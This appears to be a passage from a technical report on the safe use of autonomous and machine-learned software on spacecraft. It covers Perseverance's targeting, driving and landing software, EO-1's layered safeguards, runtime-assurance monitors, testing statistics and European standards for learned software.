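Lu and colleagues use the term control authority for the commands or mission decisions that a learned program can change. The table ranks six kinds of authority by the worst likely result of an error, starting with the mildest.

| Role | Worst likely result of an error | Flown example | Learned or hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that people check on the ground | Wasted staff time, if the checks work | Perseverance's AI-planned drives | Learned |
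| Sorting data on board | Permanent loss of some data | Phi-Sat-1's cloud detector | Learned |
| Choosing instrument targets | Wasted observing time | AEGIS on three Mars rovers | Hand-written |
| | | PIXL adaptive sampling on Perseverance | Mostly learned |
| Scheduling | Lost days, or a flat battery if nothing intervenes | Perseverance's onboard planner | Hand-written |
| Driving or pointing | Damage to the vehicle, or its loss | AutoNav on Perseverance | Hand-written |
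| | | InnoCube's wheel controller | Learned |
| One-time events such as landing | Loss of the mission within minutes | Terrain-relative navigation on Perseverance | Hand-written |

On the Perseverance rover, machine-learning software advises people or chooses where to measure, while hand-written software controls driving and landing. A neural network has controlled the orientation of the InnoCube satellite, but InnoCube can tumble without harm.

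The order is only a rough guide. A sorting program that deletes the only close-up pictures of a comet does more damage than a scheduler that wastes an afternoon, and a targeting program that can only add measurements is safer than either. A reviewer should identify the worst command the program could send on this particular spacecraft and work out what would happen next.

### Choosing what to measure

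With AEGIS, a rover can start measuring after a drive without waiting for people on Earth to choose a rock. The software takes a wide picture, finds rocks that fit criteria set by the scientists, and aims a narrow-field instrument at the best one. In *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* (2022), Chien lists its use on the Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance rovers. AEGIS has just under 30,000 lines of code, and its rules for finding and ranking rocks are hand-written. If it picks badly, the rover measures an uninteresting rock, as long as other software keeps the instrument from pointing at the Sun or at the rover itself.

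PIXL, an instrument on Perseverance's arm, identifies chemical elements by firing X-rays at a rock and measuring the X-rays that come back. It scans thousands of points overnight, normally for ten seconds each. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes software that spots interesting points during the scan and has PIXL measure them for another 30 seconds. This quadruples the exposure, which doubles the signal-to-noise ratio.

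The learned part of the software is small. The software reduces each measurement to 22 numbers, one per band of X-ray energy. It then multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The team fitted the weights on Earth to earlier scans from Mars. In the rule for chromium, the weight on the chromium band is by far the largest, so a scientist can see why the rule triggers. The rule for carbonates spreads its weight over many bands, and Lawson and colleagues call it "somewhat inscrutable".

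The team flew the technique anyway, which was reasonable because the number of long measurements is capped. A typical scan takes about ten hours and allows 45 of them, or 22.5 minutes in all. If the carbonate rule triggered at random, the scan would waste less than 4 per cent of its time, and every point would still get its normal ten seconds. The team also tests each new set of rules on old Mars data, in a simulation that reproduces the instrument's behaviour exactly.

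Because the software takes long measurements at the first points that qualify, it can reach the cap and miss useful points later in the scan. On a rock called Dragon's Egg, it used all 45 of its long measurements less than halfway through. Simulations show that the rule for zirconium, a rare find, would have triggered correctly at three later points. The team can change the cap for each scan and has set it anywhere from 10 to 150.

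### Driving

AutoNav, Perseverance's driving software, could wedge a wheel or tip the rover if it chose a bad route. It uses pairs of pictures to build a height map of the ground up to 15 metres ahead, then lists possible routes in order of estimated driving time. It works down the list with a clearance check, which estimates how the wheels and body would sit on the ground along each route. According to *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (2018), the software on earlier rovers enlarged every obstacle to leave a margin. The newer check does not, which matters in Jezero, the rock-strewn crater where Perseverance landed, because too much caution makes the rover take winding routes or find none.

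*Roving on the Edge*, by Maimone, Verma and colleagues, reports that Perseverance had driven more than 42 km by 11 December 2025, over 90 per cent of it autonomously. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) also gives the 90 per cent figure. But Maimone and colleagues' breakdown by driving mode gives 75 per cent for the mode in which the rover is allowed to steer around obstacles. Their paper does not explain the difference, but 75 per cent better measures how much authority the software had. Both figures are far above the 6.4 per cent for Curiosity that Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2022) cite in *MLNav*.

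Perseverance's driving modes give the same software, AutoNav, different amounts of control. In unguarded mode, the rover follows a path sent from Earth and ignores AutoNav's assessment of the terrain. It has driven 9.9 km this way. In guarded mode, AutoNav assesses the terrain as usual but can only stop the rover at an obstacle. Perseverance has driven just 257 metres in this mode, perhaps because a rover that stops loses the rest of its drive. In full avoidance mode, AutoNav chooses the route but must stay out of zones that planners have marked.

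Engineers also set a slope limit. When Perseverance landed, AutoNav could climb no more than 16 degrees, a figure based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. The limit caused few problems on the crater floor. But for two months in the spring of 2024, Perseverance was on steeper and rockier ground, and AutoNav could not drive at all. According to Maimone and colleagues, a team then spent more than a year changing the limits and parts of the software. A cautious limit is a good way to start, but engineers need to keep checking whether it suits the terrain.

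Machine learning could help here without taking over the safety decision. The clearance check uses most of AutoNav's computing time, so Daftry and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which routes would pass it. The network puts the routes most likely to pass first, but the hand-written check must still approve any route the rover takes. The network's predictions matched the check's results about 95 per cent of the time. A wrong prediction wastes computing time or leads to a worse route, but cannot send the rover down one that fails the check.

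The gains were uneven. On simulated difficult terrain, the network cut the average number of checks from 377 to 283, and the share of drives that reached their goal rose from 69.9 to 72.5 per cent. On easy terrain, that share fell from 100 to 99.5 per cent. On terrain data from Perseverance, the number of checks fell about tenfold. All of these tests ran in simulation, so the design is promising but has no flight record.

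### Landing

Terrain-relative navigation had to work the first time. As Perseverance descended on 18 February 2021, the software compared camera images with an onboard orbital map, located the lander, and steered it to the safest ground within reach. Perseverance landed a few kilometres from the river delta that its scientists most wanted to study. The software used hand-written matching rules and a hazard map that people had prepared in advance, so it chose among places that engineers had already assessed.

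Before the landing, Swati Mohan, who led the mission's guidance operations, put the chance of landing safely in Jezero at 80 to 85 per cent without the technique and 99 per cent with it. On those figures, using a new technique in the most dangerous role was the cautious choice, because Jezero was too rough for the old method.

The team behind NASA's OSIRIS-REx probe made a similar switch before collecting a sample from the asteroid Bennu. They had planned to navigate by laser, a plan established only for the smooth surface they expected. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) describes how the surface proved rocky. The team judged laser navigation too risky for the touchdown and replaced it with an experimental method that used images.

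### Layers of protection on Earth Observing-1

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was a NASA satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Its Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment is the best-documented case of new software commanding a spacecraft for years. The software searched pictures on board for eruptions, floods, melting ice and cloud, then rewrote the satellite's schedule to take more pictures. This cut the response time from days to hours. Some of the picture analysis used machine learning, but the software that planned and issued commands was hand-written.

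The EO-1 satellite had cost over $100 million, but it was about three years old and in its extended mission, so there was much less left to lose. In *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004) accordingly treated a missed picture as an "unfortunate although tolerable failure" and put most of their limited testing into making sure the software could not endanger the satellite.

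Three programs worked in sequence, each checking the output of the one above it. A planner scheduled activities over tens of minutes, and an executive turned each activity into commands over a few seconds. The original flight software carried out the commands, and its fault protection could reject any that looked dangerous, whatever their source. All the new software's commands passed through a single bridge, which operators could close from the ground.

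The team also kept some jobs away from the new software. People on the ground still calculated when each target would come into view and managed the momentum of the satellite's wheels, which was complicated because the satellite had three wheels instead of four. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, the software ran on the data recorder's computer, not the main one. After each early test, engineers reset that computer, which restarted with its original software.

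Before the flight, specialists in each part of the satellite listed the ways in which the new software could harm it. Chien counts more than 80. For each one, the team asked what the operators, the planner, the executive and the flight software could do to prevent it. According to Tran, Chien and colleagues (2005), in *Safe Agents in Space*, they built every safeguard that took reasonable effort. Two of the hazards looked like this:

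| Safeguard in | Instrument stays on too long and overheats | Instrument looks at the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground operations | Check that an "off" command follows each "on" command in time | Check the satellite's orientation whenever the covers are open |
| Planner | Schedule "on" and "off" together, within the time limit | Plan turns only when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Time the instrument and switch it off | Block turns while the covers are open |
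| Flight software | Shut the instrument down | Go into safe mode if open covers point near the Sun |

In safe mode, a spacecraft typically shuts down everything it can spare, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for commands from the ground. Other safeguards matter too. EO-1's fault protection was "not foolproof", Tran and colleagues warn, so the team tried never to send the satellite into a dangerous situation, even when they expected fault protection to rescue it.

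If each of the four safeguards missed one dangerous command in ten, and they failed independently, only one in 10,000 would get through, but EO-1's safeguards were not fully independent. The team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's model of the satellite to keep the two consistent. This prevents copying errors, but it also carries any mistake in the model over to the checks. Cichy and colleagues give an example in which a comment says that an instrument cover must be open, while the condition itself requires it to be closed. The check generated for the executive has the same mismatch. This may be only a quirk of naming, but if the planner's condition was wrong, the executive could not have caught the error.

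The software passed 20 flight tests between January and May 2004. By July 2005 JPL had counted about 25 anomalies, four of which led to lost pictures and none to the loss of the satellite. Most of the anomalies came from errors in the model of the satellite, and several were false alarms. In July 2004, for example, the executive blocked a transmission because the transmitter's voltage was wrong, but the voltage could only be right once the transmitter was on. The same set of rules kept the executive from erasing the recorder until a transmission had succeeded, so the pictures were still there for operators to send down by hand.

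NASA had planned a six-month trial of the software, but it became the satellite's main operating system in late 2004 and remained so until the mission ended in 2017. Yearly operating costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million between the 2005 and 2006 budgets, and JPL credits the software with about half of the saving. JPL built the software, so it had a reason to overstate that share. But the satellite's managers kept using the software for more than twelve years, which suggests it was useful.

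### A monitor and a trusted backup

EO-1's safeguards mostly checked commands one at a time. That does not work well for a neural network that adjusts a spacecraft's reaction wheels every second, because adjustments that are harmless individually can together turn a telescope towards the Sun. The check has to cover where the spacecraft is turning.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common solution, the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller runs the system in normal operation. If a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a simple, verified backup controller. The untrusted controller can be a neural network, a complicated conventional program or a human pilot. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which can be short programs whose behaviour they can analyse completely.

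The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a telescope must never point within 30° of the Sun. It is turning straight towards the Sun at 0.5° per second, the backup can brake at 0.05° per second squared, and the monitor checks every 2 seconds. While braking, the telescope turns through

0.5² ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 2.5°

The telescope can also turn 0.5 × 2 = 1° between checks, so the monitor must switch at any check where the telescope is closer than 30 + 2.5 + 1 = 33.5° to the Sun. If the monitor does nothing when the telescope is at 33.6°, the telescope will be at 32.6° at the next check and will stop at 30.1°.

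The margin grows quickly with speed. At 1° per second the braking distance is 10° and the gap between checks adds 2°, so the limit becomes 42°. A fixed limit of 42° would close off about 13 per cent of the sky, compared with 7 per cent for the zone itself. Having the monitor calculate the margin from the current speed is better, because a telescope moving slowly can then work close to the edge.

The calculation also assumes that the backup takes effect at once, so the margin is reliable only if engineers know how the hardware behaves. With the 20-second lag that InnoCube's wheels sometimes showed, a telescope turning at 0.5° per second would travel another 10°, and the limit would have to be 43.5°.

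Some systems adjust the untrusted controller's command gradually as the limit approaches, which disturbs the work less than a sudden switch to the backup. Others repeatedly calculate the path the backup would follow from the present state. The untrusted controller stays in control as long as the latest path is safe. If a new calculation finds no safe path, the spacecraft follows the last safe one. This can protect the spacecraft even if nobody has verified the backup in advance.

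Enforcing several limits at once is much harder than enforcing one. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024) considers a spacecraft that has to keep a sensor pointed away from the Sun, its solar panels towards the Sun, its antenna towards the ground station and its parts within their temperature limits. A backup that turns the spacecraft away from the Sun might slowly drain the battery. The battery limit is also hard to enforce because the panels produce no power once they face more than 90° from the Sun, and a small turn in any direction doesn't change that. A monitor that searches for the direction that increases power can't find one, so engineers have to give it another way to find the Sun.

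Some researchers instead build the limit into training by penalizing the program whenever it breaks a rule. Lu and colleagues point out that a penalty encourages compliance but does not enforce it. Methods that cap the average number of violations have a similar weakness, because a program can stay under the cap and still break the rule on a particular flight. Lu and colleagues also note that when a study combines a learned program with a conventional safeguard, the results apply to the combination. A proposal that cites such a study but leaves out the safeguard therefore has evidence for a different system.

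### Where these limits fail

Every safeguard described so far relies on a safe state to fall back on. A rover can usually stop, and an orbiting satellite can usually point its panels at the Sun and wait, but a lander a few kilometres above Mars cannot stop and wait. If the pictures had not matched the map, Perseverance could have carried on with its radar and landed wherever it happened to be, but it could not have paused to wait for instructions. OSIRIS-REx, however, could fire its thrusters and back away because Bennu's gravity is so weak, and its software would have done so if it had predicted a touchdown on dangerous ground. A new landing technique therefore has to be proven more thoroughly beforehand, unless the designers can find a point at which the craft can still turn back.

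A monitor also fails when it depends on the same bad information as the program it supervises. If the telescope measures its direction with a gyroscope that drifts by 0.01° per second, the reading is 6° out after ten minutes. The monitor could then switch at an indicated 33.5° when the telescope is really at 27.5°, already inside the forbidden zone. A separate Sun sensor would detect the error, but a better monitor using the same gyroscope would not. If a tenth of dangerous commands come from faults that also give the monitor wrong information, and it stops 99 per cent of the others, about 11 per cent get through. Stopping 99.9 per cent of the others would reduce that only to about 10 per cent.

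Perseverance has a newer system with the same limitation. It locates the rover by matching its pictures to an orbital map, which lets the rover drive further without help from Earth. *NASA's Perseverance rover now has its own 'GPS' on Mars*, a Space.com report, explains that hazards had become less of a limit on the rover's range. The matching runs on a phone processor, from the same family of chips that Ingenuity used, and its memory has started to fail. Maimone and colleagues found at least 46 unreliable bits, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts a position only if two runs agree, normally to within 10 cm. On 2 February 2026 the first attempt failed a memory check, the next two agreed, and the rover accepted the result. Repeating the calculation protects well against random memory errors but not against an error in the map, which would give both runs the same wrong answer.

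False alarms create pressure to switch safeguards off. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that its software for measuring motion from pictures kept failing. That stretch produced 42 per cent of all such failures in the mission, and the rover's fault protection halted two drives. For the next drive, planners disabled the usual response and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover is designed to be able to free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. They also knew that the ground was firm. Replacing a safeguard with a looser one based on a known physical limit is much easier to defend than turning it off.

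Deleted data has no backup. No monitor can detect that a discarded picture showed something new, because if it could, the sorting program would have kept the picture. EO-1's team avoided this problem during testing by having the software run a dummy command instead of deleting pictures it classified as too cloudy. The satellite sent down both the picture and the software's decision so that people could compare them.

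Dustwatch could do something similar throughout its mission by sending a random sample of the pictures that its software rejects. If 2 per cent of the rejected pictures showed storms, a sample of 100 would include at least one storm picture about 87 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The team would learn that the software was making mistakes, but would not recover the storm pictures left out of the sample. For a flyby that happens once, sampling is not enough. It would be safer to let the software choose only the order in which pictures are sent, and to keep every picture on the recorder until someone on Earth has approved its deletion.

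## Testing software that makes its own decisions

Limits and monitors reduce the harm new software can do, but engineers still have to check both the software and the monitors. Verification checks that a program meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. For example, a scheduler that protected the battery by never scheduling anything would pass a test of the battery rule, but it would be useless.

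Software that chooses its own actions is harder to check than a fixed list of commands, which engineers can run through a simulator to see most of what it will do. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that Perseverance's onboard planner has rebuilt its schedule between 5 and 55 times a Martian day, about 16 on average. Each new schedule depends on how long earlier activities took, how cold the motors are and how much charge the battery holds. If each of those 16 occasions had only three possible outcomes, a single day could unfold in about 43 million ways (3¹⁶).

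### Testing, expert review and formal methods

Chien groups the ways of checking flight software into testing, informal methods and formal methods. Testing means running the program, or parts of it, on chosen inputs and comparing the results with those expected. It runs the real code, sometimes on the real computer, so it can expose mistakes that nobody suspected. But a passed test shows only that the program worked on that input. Testing is also expensive, because someone has to build the simulators and work out the right answer for every case.

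Informal methods, or expert review, include design reviews, code walkthroughs, safety analysis and coding rules. Reviewers can find flaws before any code exists, and they can notice that a requirement is wrong, which a test based on that requirement would miss. For Perseverance's planner, the team derived a formula for how the running time grows with the number of activities, which matters because the rover's processor is slow and shared. Reich and Chien explain that, partly because of this analysis, the team replaced a search for the right moment to start heating a motor with a lookup table, which takes the same time on every run and is certain to finish. But expert review depends on the reviewers' skill and attention, and the work grows with the size of the program.

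Formal methods use mathematics or exhaustive search to prove that a program has some property, or to find a case where it doesn't. The simplest tools are static analysers, which scan the code without running it and flag known kinds of mistake, such as using a variable before giving it a value. Four of them checked the Curiosity rover's software. Model checking, which engineers used on Remote Agent, is more powerful. It exhaustively searches the program itself or a simplified model of it, and reports any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule.

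Before Remote Agent flew, the model checker SPIN found several concurrency bugs in its executive. Like the deadlock in space, these errors appear only when threads take their steps in an unlucky order. Testing is bad at finding them because two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester normally can't control which one occurs. A model checker can cover every order, but only for code that someone has modelled, and no one had modelled the code that deadlocked. Researchers later isolated that fault by applying formal methods to a Java version of the flight code.

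Flight projects have seldom used verification tools more advanced than static analysers. In Chien's survey of autonomy software, testing and expert review made up most of the verification work on every mission.

A formal proof requires an exact specification of the program, how it executes and the rule to be checked. Writing this specification takes a great deal of effort, mostly for the sake of the proof, and it can contain mistakes. Spacecraft are also hard to represent in a formal language. A single problem may involve positions, pointing angles, battery charge and several clocks that keep time at different resolutions, each of which is difficult for the tools to handle.

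Another reason is tractability, meaning whether the search can finish. Each yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so 50 of them allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take a computer about 36 years to check at a million a second. Engineers can search part of the space instead, which often finds faults faster than ordinary testing, but an incomplete search proves nothing about the states it skipped. The last reason is expertise. World-class specialists carried out the concurrency analysis for Curiosity, and few projects can hire them.

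*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) shows how these difficulties combine. It describes a simulated Curiosity rover with a program that chose its own route between a few waypoints while avoiding radiation. The model checker used for the decision-making program could not check the messages between the program and the hardware, so the team needed a second model checker for those. They also needed a theorem prover for the way the program interpreted its sensors.

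Cardoso and colleagues proved, among other properties, that whenever the rover sets off for a waypoint, it will eventually believe that it has arrived. A rover with faulty navigation could satisfy this property without reaching the waypoint. They therefore added monitors that check, while the rover runs, whether actual conditions match the assumptions in the proofs.

Chien still expects formal methods to become essential, because testing and review get harder as autonomous programs grow. For now, a reviewer can reasonably expect static analysis of all the code and model checking of the small pieces where threads interact.

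### The test campaign for Perseverance's planner

JPL did most of the software testing for the planner's first release in spring 2022, more than a year after Perseverance landed. The rover was already working under the old system of fixed instructions, so the testers had time and a large stock of real plans. Parjan and Gaines describe how they split the planner's specification into 154 requirements and covered these with 32 verification activities, each a set of related test cases. A matrix linked each requirement to the activities that provided evidence for it, and many requirements had several. Reviewers approved the tests before the engineers ran them, then examined the results.

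In one verification test, engineers built a chain of four dependent activities, A to D, and made some of them fail on purpose. In one case they left out the commands for C, so the planner could not schedule it. If operators had specified that D needs C to have finished, the planner should drop D as well. If they had specified that D may run once C has finished or has failed to be scheduled, D should still run. The planner behaved correctly in both versions. The drivers planned to use the second kind of dependency so that the rover could lose one activity without losing everything after it.

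The team ran these tests on a series of simulators and testbeds, each closer to the real rover than the one before:

| Testbed | Real parts | Simulated parts | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner | Everything else | Trying out test cases quickly |
| Workstation test set | All the flight software | Computer, battery, heating, motors, instruments | Most of the official test runs |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computer | Battery, heating, motors, instruments | Timing, and heating while the rover sleeps |
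| Vehicle System Testbed | A nearly identical rover on Earth | Only the Martian surroundings | Complete runs with driving and photography |

The simpler testbeds are much faster. The workstation version ran six to eight times faster than real time, so a Martian day took three or four hours, and engineers could run many copies at once. The rover on Earth needs a full day to test a day of operation. A sensible test campaign therefore uses the cheap simulators to find as many faults as possible and keeps the expensive testbeds for problems that depend on real hardware.

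The campaign relied mainly on tests of single functions. The engineers also took plans that Perseverance had carried out between its 100th and 600th days on Mars, converted them into the planner's format and ran them. Real plans contain combinations that a test writer might never think of. But these plans spanned only about three-quarters of a Martian year, and heating depends on the season, so the replays could not have covered every kind of weather that the rover would meet.

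JPL had tested the software on Earth Observing-1 mainly by running whole scenarios with varied settings. Reich and Chien judged this insufficient for a rover, because conditions vary more on the surface of Mars than in orbit and a rover's activities are less predictable. The team also dropped formal Monte Carlo testing, which runs a program many times with randomly varied conditions, because it considered the real plans and data a better basis for tests. It would have considered Monte Carlo testing critical if the planner had been needed at landing, when no such data existed.

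By the end of the first campaign, the testers had found and resolved 57 anomalies. Several critical ones involved heating. Motors must warm up before use, two activities can share one warm-up, and a separate unit takes over the heating while the main computer sleeps. For each anomaly, the team either corrected the software or gave operators a rule to avoid it. When the next version of the flight software arrived, the testers reran a large part of the campaign on it, because a correction can break something elsewhere.

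Integration tests also showed that plans covering several days needed more activities than the designers had expected, so the team brought forward a feature planned for the second release. The planner now holds up to 100 activities and considers a smaller set at a time. Checking the software against its original specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification allowed for too few activities.

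Reich and Chien later reported slightly different totals: 35 verification activities, 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidance items passed, and 59 problem reports from testing. By early 2025 the team had also recorded six anomalies in flight, none serious enough to make operators go back to the old system. Engineers can rerun the same scheduling code on Earth under the conditions the planner faced on Mars and follow every step, which makes such faults much easier to diagnose.

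### How many faults are left

Testing never finds everything. One way to estimate what remains is to use the residual defect rate, the number of faults per thousand lines of code that other software still contained after its developers had finished checking it. The planner has about 56,000 lines. Chien quotes rates from several surveys, and multiplying them by 56 gives:

| Kind of software | Remaining defects per 1,000 lines | Implied number in the planner |
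|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle avionics | 0.1 | 6 |
| Leading software companies | 0.2 | 11 |
| Broad survey of released software | 1.4 | 78 |
| Military systems | 5 to 55 | 280 to 3,080 |

JPL's process was far stricter than most, so the range of 6 to 78 seems more plausible than the military figures. The six anomalies in flight come to about 0.1 per thousand lines, the same as the Shuttle's rate, but this comparison is loose. Some of the anomalies may not have been faults in the code, and one rover had used the planner for only 16 months, so other faults may not have appeared yet.

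The count doesn't give the probability of failure, because defects vary in severity. A defect might misspell a warning message or drain the battery overnight. Seventy-eight defects that each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending the mission add about 0.8 per cent to the added failure probability, q, but six defects add about 5 per cent if just one of them has a 1-in-20 chance of doing so. Some faults almost certainly remain, so the estimate is a good reason to keep safe mode and other safeguards, but it is little help in judging whether q is below the break-even value.

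### How many clean trials support a claim

Suppose that a new program has an added failure probability of q on each mission. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. To support the claim that the true value is lower than q, a team can require enough trials that a program as bad as q would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

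n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q)

For small q, this is roughly 3/q. The first two rows below use the break-even values from the earlier worked example, the first without wider harm and the second with $2,000 million of it.

| Claim to support | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| q below 8.1% | 36 | 57 |
| q below 2.9% | 102 | 162 |
| q below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| q below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

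The last column applies only if the team doesn't change the program after the failure. If engineers correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

Because q is the chance of losing the whole mission, each trial has to cover a whole mission. A trial of a landing program simulates a few minutes of descent, so 300 trials take little computing time. For Dustwatch, the hypothetical Mars orbiter with a two-year mission, 102 trials add up to 204 years of operation. At six times real time, they would take 34 years on one workstation or about four months on a hundred.

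It also means that a long record on one spacecraft is weaker evidence than it seems. The planner's 10,688 scheduling cycles covered only about one Martian year. If a mission lasts a Martian year, those cycles count as one trial, and by the formula one clean trial supports only the claim that q is below 95 per cent. Engineers' much better grounds for trusting the planner come from its design, its tests and the fault protection around it.

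The formula assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the mission will meet. If one mission in twenty runs into a severe dust storm, the program always fails in storms, and the simulator has none, the program could pass 10,000 trials and q would still be 5 per cent. Running the same plan 300 times is no better, because it only repeats one trial. Errors in the simulator matter too, as InnoCube's lagging wheels showed.

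The formula does not apply to the planner's 182 test cases either, because engineers chose them to provoke particular behaviour. That is the best way to find faults, but it does not produce a random sample of days on Mars. A project needs chosen cases to find the faults, then randomly varied missions to estimate q.

Testing a safeguard can take far fewer trials than testing the program it protects. If a protective layer blocks 29 dangerous commands in a row, that supports the claim that it stops at least nine in ten. On the pessimistic assumptions that the program issues one dangerous command on every mission and that a quarter of unblocked ones are fatal, the chance of a fatal command getting through is then at most 2.5 per cent per mission. Testing the program alone would take 119 clean missions to support the same figure. This reasoning holds only if the 29 commands resemble those the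 program would really issue, including those it would issue when its sensors are wrong.

### What changes with machine learning

Engineers can write down what Perseverance's planner must do and construct a test to check it, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for what a dust storm looks like in a grid of pixels. This is why teams use machine learning to detect storms. Labelled pictures replace the specification, and the team can set only a statistical target, such as missing fewer than 2 per cent of storms.

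The trial formula also applies to this target, and it requires the network to recognise 149 storm pictures it has never seen, without an error. The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the body that writes Europe's common space standards, explains how to set such pictures aside. Engineers should train the network on one set of data, compare candidate versions on another, and use a final set only once, to measure the chosen version. If the team kept adjusting the network after looking at the final set, the score would gradually come to measure how well they had fitted the network to that set.

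For small collections, a common split is 80 per cent for training and 10 per cent each for validation and final testing. A team with 10,000 pictures would then have 1,000 for the final test. If one in twenty of those showed a storm, the test would include 50 storm pictures, and even a perfect score would support only a claim that the software misses fewer than about 6 per cent of such pictures. Pictures of the same storm also resemble each other, so the evidence would be even weaker.

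Few missions have enough real data from their destination to train and test a neural network. ECSS notes that engineers often have to fill the gap with simulated pictures, altered copies of real ones, or pictures taken with the real equipment in a laboratory. Any of these can differ from pictures taken in space in ways that are hard to measure. If the test pictures come from the same simulator as the training pictures, a high score shows mainly that the network has learned the simulator.

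Training is also partly random, so the same data and procedure can produce a different network each time. A team has to test again after retraining a network, or after shrinking it to fit a flight computer, for example by storing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) with fewer digits. ECSS advises repeating the tests on the shrunken version and again on the flight hardware.

The inputs may change after launch, which engineers call data drift. A camera sensor can wear out and produce darker pictures until the software no longer finds the object it is steering towards. Performance can fall even when every picture is of a kind that the team tested. Suppose a network is right on 98 per cent of bright pictures and 80 per cent of dim ones. If 5 per cent of the test pictures were dim, it scored 97.1 per cent overall. When dust in the air makes half the pictures dim, the same network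 scores 89 per cent and makes nearly four times as many mistakes.

Drift is particularly dangerous when the network also chooses which data to send home. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drifting filter can discard the pictures that would reveal its mistakes. People on Earth then see only what the filter kept, so they have no evidence of a fault and no examples for retraining. The paper proposes keeping some pictures chosen without the network, like the random sample suggested for Dustwatch, and keeping more of them as soon as the inputs look unusual. A corrected network would control the data only after passing new checks.

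In a case study using disaster images, this system delivered 14.3 per cent more of the critical pictures than a simpler rule-based method under the same transmission limit. The size of the gain is uncertain because the designers made the comparison themselves and used only one set of images, but the basic precaution is sound regardless.

Radiation can cause faults that ordinary tests don't reveal. A charged particle can flip a bit in memory, and the effect on a stored weight depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit format, flipping the last bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In both cases the program keeps running and may show no sign of a fault. ECSS suggests deliberately flipping bits in the weights and measuring how far performance falls. Storing several copies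 of the weights and taking a majority vote can protect against such errors. Three copies of a network as small as InnoCube's would need little memory, but storing extra copies is harder for networks of many megabytes.

### What the rules require

ECSS's machine-learning guidance excludes Category A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, for example by killing someone, with nothing else in place to prevent the harm. The European categories run from A to D, like NASA's risk classes, but they grade software by the harm its failure could do. Software whose failure could lose a mission is Category B if it has no backup. If it has an independent backup, the main program drops to Category C, and a software backup becomes Category B. A project can therefore loosen the requirements on a learned program by backing it up with a conventional one, as long as it checks the conventional program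 thoroughly.

The guidance concerns software that learns from data. ECSS considers its existing standards adequate for hand-written rules, because reviewers can inspect and test those in the usual way. For learned software, it recommends that a project:

- define the range of conditions in which the software will operate, such as the brightness of the pictures, and show that the data cover it
- treat the learned model as a sealed box and list what happens to the spacecraft if its output is missing, wrong or late
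- add a separate safeguard for any failure that could end the mission, and never use one learned model as the safeguard for another
- record inputs and outputs in flight, so that people on the ground can detect drift

ECSS illustrates the safeguard with a lander that uses a learned model to estimate its height above the Moon. An error in the estimate could make the lander fire its engine too early, which wastes fuel it may be able to spare, or too late, which makes it crash. A conventional program therefore estimates the height at the same time, and another check measures how closely the incoming data resemble the training data. When the two estimates disagree and the data are unlike the training data, the lander uses the conventional estimate, which is less precise but more predictable.

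For some networks, engineers can formally prove that the output stays within a safe range for every permitted input, or that a slight change to a picture cannot change its label. ECSS warns that such proofs become difficult even for fairly small networks and can take more computing than training did. Lu and colleagues add that a proof about a network does not show that the spacecraft it steers is safe, since commands that are each within limits can still add up to a dangerous turn.

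NASA's general software directive, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in 2022. It requires projects to trace requirements to code and tests, and to use static analysers. For safety-critical code, the tests must also show that every condition in every decision can change the outcome by itself. This is a demanding standard for hand-written software such as the planner, but it shows very little about a neural network. The program that runs a network performs almost the same arithmetic on every picture, so a single picture can exercise nearly all of the code while testing hardly any of the behaviour. A project could therefore satisfy the rule without learning how often the network is wrong.

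In late 2024 ECSS noted that neither ESA nor other space agencies had finished a standard for approving this kind of software, so each project had to define its own. ECSS (2025) revised its general software standard in April 2025, and a chart of planned and published standards by ECSS (2025) lists a separate one on machine learning, apparently still in preparation that October. ESA has also run a project to test checking methods on three uses: spotting faults in satellite data, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. Until a standard exists, a reviewer should ask a project to write down its acceptance criteria before it sees the test results, so that the team can't choose criteria its network happens to meet.

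The research offers limited help in setting those criteria. In their 2026 review of reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues find uneven evidence on safety, on behaviour outside the training conditions and on running the programs on board. Only 14 of the 203 papers drew their main evidence from outside pure simulation, and that count includes work on physical testbeds and flight-type hardware or software as well as tests in orbit. In one simulated scheduling study, learned programs reached about 80 per cent of a theoretical maximum when image requests were spread evenly over the Earth, but the best of them reached only 68 per cent when the requests clustered around cities.

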